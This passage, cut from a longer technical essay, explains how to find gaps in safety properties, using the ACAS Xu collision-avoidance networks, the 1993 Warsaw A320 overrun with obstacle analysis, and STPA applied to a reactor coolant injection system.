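for every *x* in *X*, *N*(*x*) is in *Y*.

A collision results from many advisories, each of which changes the aircraft's course and so the network's next input. A closed-loop property describes this whole cycle, for example "no flight that starts with the aircraft far apart ever brings them within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude". Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the original open-loop properties as "only sanity checks".

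These properties have little to do with collisions, as the exact input ranges in Katz and colleagues' appendix show. Six of the ten (1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10) limit unnecessary advice, and the other four require a turn. Of those four, property 3 applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying toward each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves the drone sideways by about 22 feet in that time. Property 5 applies at 250 to 400 feet, in a network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so property 5 takes effect only after one has occurred.

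Reading the properties is enough to find a gap. Suppose a drone and another aircraft at the same altitude fly straight at each other, each at 500 feet per second, and the drone's system outputs "clear of conflict" for the whole minute until they collide. The drone is too slow for properties 1 to 4 and too fast for property 5. Property 6 excludes intruders straight ahead, and the other four concern networks for different vertical times. A system could therefore satisfy all ten properties and do nothing in a simple head-on encounter. The real networks may well output a turn in this case, but determining whether they prevent collisions in every case requires analysing the closed loop.

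### Searching backward from the collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions. They defined a state as unsafe if the two aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally. Each flight starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range.

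The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the drone also keeps its speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone carries out every advisory exactly and at once. A counterexample is more convincing under such assumptions, though a proof of safety is less useful. In the notation for coverage, they make *A*, the set of sequences consistent with the assumptions, very small. Weakening them, for instance by allowing intruders to turn as well, only adds sequences to *A*, so any collision already in *A* remains there.

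The method is backward reachability, which means computing the states that can lead to a given outcome. Bak and Tran first divided the unsafe states into small groups, using 4 squares for position, 11 ranges of drone speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 vertical situations (level flight, or altitudes that converge). Multiplied together, these give 1,267,200 partitions. For each partition, the program works as follows:

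1. It runs the aircraft's motion backward for one second, to find every state from which the last advisory leads into the partition.
2. It rounds those states to a grid, runs the networks on each grid point, and keeps the points where a network would really have given that advisory.
3. If no points are left, nothing leads into the partition. If one of them lies beyond the system's range, the program has found a flight that starts safely and ends in a near collision. Otherwise it goes back another second.

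In symbols, let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state one second after state *s* under advisory *a*, and let *N*(*s*) be the advisory that the networks give in *s*. The predecessors of a set *S* are

Pre(*S*) = {*s* : *f*(*s*, *N*(*s*)) ∈ *S*}.

Let *U* be the set of unsafe states. The system is unsafe exactly when a starting state is in *U*, Pre(*U*), Pre(Pre(*U*)) or a later set in this sequence.

Rounding keeps the number of network runs finite and makes the method work for a network of any design. But the search then covers a slightly different system, one that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran therefore took each flight that ended in a collision and replayed it with the original networks. When the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with a real counterexample for the original.

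It ended with counterexamples, usually in less than a minute.

### The tail chase

In the most worrying case, a drone is flying at 114 feet per second (78 mph). An intruder is more than 11 miles behind it at the same altitude, flying at 1,100 feet per second (750 mph). The drone is about 2,200 feet to the left of the intruder's path and moving further away from it. If both kept flying straight, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart.

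For seven seconds, the system's advisory is "clear of conflict". Then, for the remaining 54 seconds, it tells the drone to turn right. By the end, the drone has turned almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the two aircraft are 253 feet apart. This near collision would not have happened without the system.

None of the ten properties applies at any point in this flight. The drone is too slow for the first four, the intruder is too fast for the fifth, the two headings are never in the range the sixth covers, and the rest apply only at other values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Proving all ten for every network would not have prevented the collision.

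An intruder at 750 mph is extreme, though within the range of speeds on which the designers trained the networks. But Bak and Tran also found a near collision with an intruder at 390 feet per second (266 mph), after a flight of 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and the input for the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause. Katz and colleagues had also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory, but that kind of test would miss this fault because the two directions, though adjacent in the sky, are at opposite ends of the input range.

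Other counterexamples have a different cause. In one, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining.

### What random simulation finds

Engineers commonly evaluate collision-avoidance systems by simulating many encounters and counting near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that count while causing some new collisions, like the tail chase, if it prevents many more.

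To see whether simulation would have found the same problems, Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of random encounters for each vertical situation. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the original evaluation. In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe flights on average, or about one in 88,000. When the altitudes converged, the average was 0.07, because a collision also requires the aircraft to reach the same altitude at the right moment. At that rate, a single batch would have about a 93% chance of containing no collisions.

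The random simulations also missed unsafe cases across whole ranges of speed. In 150 million simulated level flights, no unsafe case had a drone faster than 452 feet per second or an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. Backward search found unsafe level-flight cases with a drone at 882 feet per second and with an intruder at 390 feet per second.

Simulation can estimate how often a gap matters, which backward search cannot do. The original evaluation drew its encounters from realistic flight patterns, included sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. There is no such estimate for the tail chase. An auditor who wants to weight a catalogue's scenarios by expected loss still needs simulations or flight records, but can use backward search to choose which encounters to simulate.

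### What Bak and Tran could prove

Many of the counterexamples had a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with only fast drones. For drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded-input version safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original networks.

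This result is narrow because the speed range begins at 680 mph, which few drones reach, and the proof guarantees nothing about the networks without rounding. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that engineers could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the sets slightly.

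Earlier attempts worked forward, from the starting states to everything the aircraft might do next. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for HorizontalCAS, their own simpler system inspired by ACAS Xu. With the drone at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, they proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed when they gave both aircraft the same speed or allowed position errors of 5%. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves, with both aircraft at the same altitude, fixed initial speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and an intruder first detected at 8,000 feet. It proved 90.3% of the starting states safe after 12 days of computing.

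The other 9.7% may or may not be dangerous. Forward methods of this kind overestimate where the aircraft can go, so a proof can fail because a collision is possible or only because the estimate is too loose. For an audit, that is a serious disadvantage compared with a method that produces a specific flight ending in a collision.

### Using the method in an audit

Bak and Tran were looking for failures of particular networks. An auditor can check the coverage of a property before any network exists, by changing one step of the search. Instead of keeping the states where a network *would* give the advisory, the auditor keeps those where the property *permits* it:

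Pre*ₚ*(*S*) = {*s* : *f*(*s*, *a*) ∈ *S* for some advisory *a* that the property permits in *s*}.

If the search gets back to a starting state, it has found a gap and the sequence of events that demonstrates it. The head-on encounter above is one such gap. If the search runs out of states without reaching a starting state, the property covers the loss in this model.

By the same reasoning, one repair is to find a set *W* that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, such that from each state in *W* at least one advisory always leads to a state in *W*. The system must then choose such an advisory every time. This is still a property of single outputs, but it rules out collisions because a flight that starts in *W* stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. Julian and Kochenderfer mention earlier work that derived network properties from the aircraft's dynamics in a similar way.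 The original ten properties failed to rule out collisions because nobody had derived them from the loss.

Sometimes no such set exists. If the intruder is fast enough and the drone detects it too late, no choice of advisories will prevent a collision, and the designers have to change something else, such as the detection range or the places where the drone may fly.

One of the method's two main requirements is a world model, and the search finds only paths that exist in that model. Bak and Tran's model contains one intruder, which never turns. A model's assumptions about the physical world can also be false, as in the runway case that follows. Adding to the model takes a lot of computation. On Bak and Tran's first grid, a second intruder that could be anywhere within range would multiply the number of partitions by more than a hundred million.

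The search also requires a loss that someone can define as a set of states. Aviation has an agreed figure of 500 feet. For a harm such as "the operator stops paying attention to the warnings", an auditor would first have to decide what to measure and what threshold to set, and the quality of the search would depend on those choices.

### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes an ACAS Xu benchmark that still uses the original ten properties, now checked on 186 combinations of property and network with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, the successful proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network. The benchmark is a reasonable way to compare the speed of tools, but a high score is not evidence that the aircraft stay apart.

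Closed-loop verification has become a field of its own, with a separate competition category (*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, 2026). Sheikhi and Bak proposed ACAS Xu as a benchmark for it in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023). Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues also proposed a closed-loop extension in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*.

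Most methods still work forward. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) says this is because existing backward methods scale badly, and combines new backward algorithms with established forward ones. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also searches in both directions, and a proof in either is enough. These methods verify reach-avoid properties, which require the system to avoid bad states and reach a goal within a set time, so a controller cannot pass by doing nothing.

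*Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a newer method on nine benchmarks from the 2025 competition, including one in which a car must keep its distance when the car in front brakes abruptly. The original benchmarks describe continuous motion, which the tests replace with a series of short steps. An auditor who relied on a proof from this method would have to list that replacement as an assumption, like the once-a-second check in Bak and Tran's analysis.

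Some researchers now try to avoid the errors of the ACAS Xu networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines safety nets, which keep parts of the original table for situations where the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues instead compress the tables without changing any advisory, using a type of diagram that merges repeated patterns. Engineers can then check a property exactly over the complete decision logic and get a precise counterexample if it fails. This removes the disagreement between network and table, but a property of the table's advisories is still open-loop. To show that the advisories keep two aircraft apart, someone still has to model the aircraft's motion and search for a path to a collision.

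## A landing rule defeated by a wet runway

Collision-avoidance software receives the other aircraft's position as an input, but an airliner's braking software depends on whether the aircraft is on the ground, which no sensor measures directly. Engineers have to infer it from measurements such as the load on the landing gear, and the inference is an assumption that can be false.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Its spoilers and thrust reversers stayed locked for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots (133 km/h), hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the two pilots and one passenger died.

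### Nine seconds without brakes

An A320 slows down on the runway in three ways. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The wheels also have brakes. Because spoilers and reversers at full power could bring down an aircraft in flight, the computers lock them until certain conditions hold. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rules:

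- The spoilers extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- The wheel brakes work once the wheels on both sides exceed 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

The pilots had no way to override the locks on the spoilers and reversers. The flight recorder shows what followed.

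| Time (UTC) | Event | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear touches down | 770 | 170 |
| 15:33:51 | Nose gear touches down | 1,028 | 164 |
| 15:33:52 | Crew select full reverse thrust | 1,113 | 164 |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear touches down | 1,525 | 154 |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 | 148 |
| 15:34:00 | Reversers start to move | 1,756 | 144 |
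| About 15:34:01 | Wheel brakes start to work | 1,830 | 136 |
| 15:34:02 | Full reverse thrust | 1,900 | 132 |
| 15:34:19 | End of runway | 2,800 | 72 |

The aircraft weighed 58.9 tonnes, and the two shock absorbers together needed a load of 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight. At touchdown the wings were still carrying too much of the weight. The Main Commission found that lift fell far enough only when the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots, and even then the two sides had to share the load almost equally. Spoilers would have reduced the lift sooner, but the computers kept them down until most of the lift had gone.

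A rough calculation suggests that Flight 2904 would have stopped about 40 metres before the end of the runway if braking had begun when its right wheels touched down. From the left gear's touchdown to the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of 1.92 m/s². At that rate, an aircraft doing 170 knots needs about 1,990 metres to stop, and 2,030 metres remained when the right wheels touched down.

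The margin was so thin that almost any of the other problems that day could also have changed the outcome. The aircraft touched down with a tailwind of 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The control tower had reported wind from 160 degrees at 25 km/h, which on this runway is partly a headwind, but a weather front was passing over the airport and the tower's data were out of date. The pilots could have read the tailwind from a cockpit display. They were also flying 20 knots faster than usual because earlier arrivals had reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind. Lufthansa's manual allowed the extra speed but did not explain how to calculate the longer landing distance. Airbus's manual allowed only 15 extra knots, and Airbus later warned against keeping the excess until touchdown.

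The pilot then banked about three degrees to the right to counter a crosswind, so only the right wheels touched down. The crew felt the bump and wrongly believed that both sides were down, at a point when they could still have aborted the landing. Three of the four main tyres were badly worn, and deceleration fell by about 30% over the last 180 metres of wet runway.

The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the manual had affected those decisions. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) mapped the causes in the Commission's report as a graph, and concluded that the report's findings omit some fundamental causal factors mentioned in its main text.

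### A correct program and a false assumption

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it, usually discuss a simplified version of this case. Let *M* mean that the aircraft is moving on the runway, *W* that its wheels are turning, and *R* that reverse thrust is available. At every moment:

- the goal is *M* ⇔ *R*: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway;
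- the software rule is *W* ⇔ *R*;
- the assumption is *M* ⇔ *W*.

The software can detect *W* but not *M*. The rule and the assumption together entail the goal, so the design meets Zave and Jackson's condition. A programmer could also prove that the software obeys its rule. The table lists every combination in which the software obeys it.

| Moving on runway | Wheels turning | Reverse available | Rule | Goal | Example |
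|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds | Normal landing |
| No | No | No | Holds | Holds | Cruising flight |
| Yes | No | No | Holds | Fails | Wheels skimming over water |
| No | Yes | Yes | Holds | Fails | Wheels still spinning after take-off |

In the last two rows, the software is correct but the aircraft is in danger. As with the storage tank's stuck sensor, an auditor should record both scenarios as gaps even though the assumption excludes them.

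The simplified version is wrong about why the reversers stayed locked. The A320's reversers stayed locked until there was enough weight on the left shock absorber. The rule for unlocking them did not use wheel rotation, so water under the tyres could not have kept them locked. The real assumption was that an aircraft moving on a runway has at least 6,300 kg on each side, and it failed in the same way as the assumption in the simplified version.

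### Obstacle analysis

The false assumption is easy to see once someone has described an accident. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) proposes a method for finding false assumptions beforehand. It starts from goals that the software, people and equipment should achieve together. Engineers break each goal down until a single agent can be responsible for each part. A part assigned to the software is a requirement, and a part assigned to anything else is an assumption. The method treats both as goals that something might obstruct.

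Let *G* be a goal and *Dom* the known facts about the domain, such as physical laws and regulations. A condition *O* is an obstacle to *G* when

*O*, *Dom* ⊨ ¬*G*, and *O* is consistent with *Dom*.

An obstacle is a condition that, combined with the facts, implies that the goal fails. It must also be consistent with the facts, which excludes conditions that cannot occur. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a machine is running at low pressure. This goal would fail if the alarm were silent because the machine was running and still starting up, but that is not an obstacle if the machine can never be in both modes at once.

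Van Lamsweerde and Letier take the landing example from Michael Jackson and use only one direction of the assumption, namely that the wheels are turning if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

1. Negate the goal. The result is "at some moment the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning".
2. Collect facts about what has to be true for the wheels to turn. The landing gear must be out, the wheels must not be blocked, and the aircraft must not be aquaplaning. (A tyre aquaplanes when it can't squeeze any more water out from under its tread and lifts off the surface, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains.)
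3. Reverse each fact. "If the wheels are turning, the aircraft is not aquaplaning" is equivalent to "if the aircraft is aquaplaning, the wheels are not turning".
4. Put each reversed fact into the negated goal. This gives three obstacles: the aircraft is moving on the runway with its gear retracted, with its wheels blocked, or while aquaplaning.
5. Check that each obstacle can really happen by describing a scenario for it. If it is still too vague to act on, go back to step 2 and look for its causes.

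Another round of analysis would trace aquaplaning to standing water, high touchdown speed and worn tyres, the three contributors that the Main Commission identified at Warsaw. Each result can become a row in a catalogue. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from the lowest-level goals in the breakdown, where obstacles are more specific, and searching exhaustively for obstacles when the goal concerns safety.

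### When a list of obstacles is complete

A set of obstacles is complete for a goal when the absence of all of them, together with the domain facts, entails the goal:

¬*O*₁, …, ¬*O*ₙ, *Dom* ⊨ *G*.

The three obstacles above pass this test only if the analyst adds a further fact to the three that produced them: *if an aircraft is moving on the runway with its gear out, its wheels unblocked and no aquaplaning, then its wheels are turning*. The original three facts state conditions that are necessary for the wheels to turn, but not that these conditions are together sufficient. Without the further fact, the method produces a fourth obstacle, in which the wheels fail to turn for none of the three listed reasons. This obstacle resembles the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick add to a list of scenarios, except that it has a precise description and the analyst can search for its causes.

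Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness is relative to what is known about the domain. Flight 2904 shows why this matters, because the further fact sounds obvious but is false. For nine seconds the aircraft rolled on its right wheels. The left gear was out and nothing was blocking its wheels, but they had little or no contact with the runway to turn them. An analyst who accepted the further fact would have proved the list complete and stopped looking, missing a fourth obstacle that would have stayed visible if the fact had simply been left out.

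The same procedure works on the A320's actual rule. Negating the assumption gives "the aircraft is moving on the runway with less than 6,300 kg on one side". According to the accident report, both shock absorbers compress only if the wings have lost enough lift and the two sides share the load almost equally. Reversing these conditions gives two obstacles, a landing with too much lift and a landing on one side. Neither requires a wet runway or a broken part. At Warsaw, the excess lift came from extra speed that the airline's manual allowed, and the one-sided landing came from an attempt to counter a crosswind.

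Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested their method on London's ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992. One of the system's goals was for a mobilised ambulance to reach the incident within 11 minutes. The obstacles to this goal included a cancelled mobilisation, a breakdown, and a crew getting lost in an unfamiliar part of the city. Together, the obstacles they identified for the system covered the problems that had occurred in the two failures and many other possible ones. However, they had reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry into those failures, so they already knew what had gone wrong, which weakens the evidence for the method.

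### Remedies and the hazards they bring

Engineers can weaken the goal so that it requires reverse thrust only when the aircraft is moving on the runway and not aquaplaning. The software can then meet the goal, but the aircraft still has to stop. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore require engineers to adjust the related goals too, making some of them stricter. Here that might mean requiring a longer runway or banning landings in standing water. Without those changes, an overrun is as likely as before, but the specification no longer shows the problem.

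A designer who adds a second sensor must choose how to combine the two signals. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensors are independent and that each wrongly indicates "in the air" on one landing in a thousand and "on the ground" on one flight in a thousand. If either sensor can release the reversers, they stay locked by mistake on only one landing in a million, but they can deploy in the air on about one flight in 500. If both sensors must agree, the reversers can deploy in the air on only one flight in a million, but they stay locked by mistake on about one landing in 500.

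The A320's spoiler rule already accepted either of two signals, load or wheel speed, but the spoilers stayed down for nine seconds. The signals were not independent, because a wheel that barely touches the runway neither compresses its shock absorber nor spins up. Another sensor would have helped only if it measured something else, such as height above the ground, and it would have introduced new failures.

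Engineers could also change the rule itself. Lowering the 6,300 kg threshold would release the reversers earlier on a light touchdown but make an accidental release more likely. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots use spoilers and reverse thrust in an emergency regardless of the computers' conditions. This override would work whatever was blocking the release, including causes that nobody has listed. But safety would then depend on pilots never using it in the air, instead of on an assumption about the wheels. Pilots can misjudge whether they have landed, as the crew of Flight 2904 did when they wrongly believed that both sides of their aircraft were on the ground.

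Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that a new goal to deal with an obstacle may interfere with existing goals, so another round of analysis may be necessary. In an audit, each repair should add a row to the catalogue. For an override, the row would be "reverse thrust in flight", and the auditor would check it against the revised rule. Airliners still depend on such rules. SKYbrary's *Thrust Reversers*, a guide for flight crews, lists a 2010 Boeing 757 case at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, under reverser deployment and air/ground status.

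### Generating obstacles automatically

The original method required engineers to do the derivations by hand. In *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (2012), Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues automated most of this work by combining a model checker with a program that learns logical rules from examples. The model checker searches every behaviour that a model allows and finds one sequence of events that violates the goal and one that satisfies it. The learning program then proposes conditions that are true in the first and false in the second. An engineer selects the likely and severe ones, the tool adds their negations to the known facts, and the search repeats until the model checker finds no more violations.

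Their small example is a train that must stop at a stop signal. In the model, the train stops only if the driver responds and the signal is visible. The tool finds an unresponsive driver in the first round and a hidden signal in the second, after which no violations remain and the set of two obstacles is complete. A real train can also fail to stop because its brakes fail or the rails are slippery. The tool cannot find either cause, because the model doesn't include brakes or rails.

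On the ambulance system, the tool reproduced all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand and found others, including some related to the misallocation of ambulances that the inquiry had reported. The published results list six obstacles to the goal that an ambulance's arrival leads to the incident being resolved. Some of the tool's proposals were too general, such as a driver being unresponsive even when the signal is not at stop, but further experiments suggested that supplying more examples of success reduces this problem. A later paper by Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (2016), proposed a way to automate the repair step by revising goals once the obstacles are known. *Obstacle Analysis in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a retrospective by the method's inventors, Letier and van Lamsweerde, also covers emerging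 challenges.

These tools leave people to write down the goals and the facts, and language models might help with that. So far, the measurements cover only the goals. In *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 62.0% of the goals that people had identified, and it traced goals to their source text with 98.7% accuracy. It did not generate obstacles. But a goal missing from the goal model gets no obstacle analysis, so the 38% it missed would matter more to an audit than the accurate tracing. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well miss fewer goals.

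*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) examined documents that language models had written for systems engineering projects. When asked to define a system's operating conditions, a model listed factors such as sand, dust and fog but gave no limits for them or a source for finding any. An obstacle called "water on the runway" would have the same weakness, because without a depth of water and a speed, engineers cannot test whether the wheels will turn or decide which landings to forbid.

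Researchers have also begun to apply obstacle analysis to systems that contain machine learning. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) treats a model's observed failures as evidence of obstacles. Its example is a car that must always detect pedestrians and brake for them. Bad weather obstructs this goal by making an assumption about visibility false, so engineers might restrict where and when the car drives. A pedestrian too small for the system to detect obstructs the goal even in clear weather, when every assumption about visibility holds, so the engineers would have to improve the sensors or the model.

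## A reactor cooling system used to test hazard analysis methods

Obstacle analysis starts from written goals. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, starts one stage earlier, with the outcomes that people want to avoid. Analysts then work out how each command in a system could contribute to those outcomes. The results can serve as rows in a catalogue. *Hazard Analysis* (Rebstock, 2022), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes STPA as becoming the dominant method for analysing complex digital systems in the nuclear industry.

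The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include electricity companies, tried STPA and several older methods on real power-plant designs. In one trial, two MIT analysts received a diagram of an emergency cooling system but were not told that the system had previously switched itself off every time its operators tried to start it. The NRC transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) records EPRI's team describing the trial to a committee of NRC advisers.

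### A pump that switched itself off

In an emergency, a high-pressure coolant injection system pumps water into the reactor. A steam turbine drives the pump, and steam reaches the turbine through three valves. A trip valve can shut the turbine down if there is a problem, a steam admission valve opens to start it, and a governor valve regulates its speed. A digital flow control system moves the governor valve.

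Operators test the system by pressing the start button. In the test that went wrong, this happened:

1. The steam admission valve was closed but leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 rpm. The operators did not know, because the control room has a display for water flow but none for turbine speed.
2. The governor valve was wide open. The software resets it to closed only after the turbine has slowed to below about 100 rpm.
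3. The operators pressed the button, and the admission valve began to open. The software receives a demand signal only when a switch on that valve shows that it is 17% open.
4. The turbine passed 1,000 rpm before the switch changed. To protect the turbine from a leaking admission valve, the designers had programmed the software to close the governor valve at that speed if there was no demand signal. The governor valve closed and the system stopped.

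The operators tried two or three times, with the same result. From a standstill, the turbine cannot reach 1,000 rpm before the demand signal arrives, but here it was already turning. The designers had expected leaks, and the software worked as they had intended. In a real emergency, the reactor would have received no water from this system.

The protective rule, written as a safety property, is roughly that *the governor valve never stays open above 1,000 rpm without a demand signal*. Obeying the rule created the danger, as it did with the locks on the A320's spoilers.

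### STPA in four steps

Analysts begin by listing losses and hazards. Rebstock quotes the definitions in the STPA Handbook. A loss is harm to anything that stakeholders value, such as life, property or reputation, and a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in worst-case conditions. The list is usually short, with five to ten entries at most. A simplified list for the injection system could have two hazards:

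- H1: the reactor needs water and the system is not delivering it.
- H2: the turbine or pump is running in a way that damages it.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what, with downward arrows for commands and upward arrows for feedback. The operators command the flow control system, which commands the governor valve, which controls the turbine. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a process model, meaning the information it has about the thing it controls. The flow control system's process model includes turbine speed, but the operators' does not, because there is no upward arrow to them for turbine speed. An analyst can notice the missing arrow without thinking of a particular accident.

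In the third step, analysts check each command for unsafe control actions, which are ways the command can lead to a hazard in some context. There are four types: the controller fails to give the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or holds it too long. The row below illustrates this for one command.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
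|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the governor valve | A leak speeds up the turbine when nobody needs water (H2) | The reactor needs water (H1) | The valve closes only after the turbine has already run too fast (H2) | The valve stays closed after the reactor has come to need water (H1) |

Every cell includes a context, because the same command can be right in one situation and dangerous in another. Reversing the statement in a cell gives a constraint, such as that the flow control system must not close the governor valve while the reactor needs water. The constraint becomes a formal property once engineers define "needs water" using variables in the world model.

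Finally, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a correct command could fail to take effect. They examine the sensors, feedback, process models, actuators and delays in the control loop. The flow control system might close the valve during an emergency because a speed sensor reads too high, or because the demand signal is missing or late. The plant's investigation identified the late signal as the root cause of the incident. Engineers then bypassed the switch, so the start command itself provides the demand signal.

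The search for causes could go on indefinitely. *An STPA Primer* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) advises analysts to stop once they can see an effective remedy. Bypassing the switch works whatever causes the leak, so analysts don't have to list every way a valve can leak.

### Thomas's formal version

Two analysts following these steps might still think of different contexts. John Thomas, a member of Leveson's group, set out to make the third step systematic. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, defines a mathematical structure for STPA and a way to generate formal requirements from it. In this version, an unsafe control action has four parts, which can be written as

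(*c*, *t*, *a*, *x*),

where *c* is the controller, *t* is the type (the command is given or not given), *a* is the command and *x* is the context. A context assigns one value to each variable that affects whether the command is safe. If there are *k* variables with *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ possible values, the number of contexts is *n*₁ × … × *n*ₖ. Analysts list them all and judge, for each one, whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. Timing gets extra columns.

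Thomas's chapter of *An STPA Primer* uses train doors as an example. The hazards are doors closing on a person, doors opening while the train is moving or away from a station, and passengers being unable to get out in an emergency. Four variables with two values each give 16 contexts for the command "open the doors". Merging contexts that differ only in a variable that makes no difference leaves five.

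| Train | Emergency? | At a platform? | Person in doorway? | Contexts | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Either | 2 | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | 1 | No | No |

The requirements follow from the last two columns. The controller must not open the doors when

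moving ∨ (¬emergency ∧ ¬platform),

and it must open them when

stopped ∧ (emergency ∨ (platform ∧ person in doorway)).

With a time limit on the second requirement, both are safety properties in the strict sense. Each also links back to a hazard, which gives an auditor the backward half of a traceability matrix.

These requirements do not rule out the case in the bottom row of the table, where a train stands at a platform with its doors shut and nobody in the doorway. Thomas notes that this context would become hazardous if the analysis included inconvenience to passengers.

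A context with "yes" in both of the last two columns is a conflict, because the controller has no safe option. Thomas discusses a fire on a moving train, where passengers may burn if the doors stay shut and fall if they open. The table above resolves this conflict by keeping the doors shut, but that works only if the designers also change something else, for example by letting passengers walk through to the next car and applying the brakes automatically.

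The injection system had a conflict of this kind when the reactor needed water and the turbine was rolling but the demand signal had not arrived. Closing the governor valve would leave the reactor without water, and leaving it open might damage the turbine. The software followed the rule that protects the turbine. Anyone filling in the row for these conditions would have had to choose between protecting the turbine and protecting the reactor core, and would presumably have chosen the core.

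EPRI's example table for the injection system has five variables. Plant conditions can be normal or accident. Governor valve position, turbine speed and water flow can each be too high, too low or right, and the demand signal is present or absent. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 contexts for a single command, or 216 judgements if analysts consider both giving and withholding it. Thomas told the committee that this table reduces to about seven rows. He also described a Brazilian nuclear engineer who went through a 200-row table row by row in two days.

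Listing every combination is useful because it includes those an engineer would dismiss. Bruce Geddes, who presented the trial for EPRI, objected that the turbine could not be too slow while the water flow was too high. Thomas kept the row because valves leak and equipment breaks. Merging rows can lose this advantage. Geddes pointed out that treating "no demand signal" as a special case would cut the table in half, but the incident happened in the half that would be removed.

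Analysts can also make a table with hundreds of rows manageable by writing general rules, such as "opening the doors of a moving train is always hazardous", and having software fill in the table. The software reports rules that contradict each other and rows that no rule covers.

The list of contexts is complete only for the variables and values that the analysts chose. Thomas warns that analysts can list a door's values as "open" and "closed" and overlook "partly open". A missing variable is worse than a missing value. If EPRI's table had combined "the reactor needs water" and "the software has received a demand signal" into one variable, no row could have described the incident. This is the same kind of gap as the storage tank's cracked wall.

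### What the blind trial established

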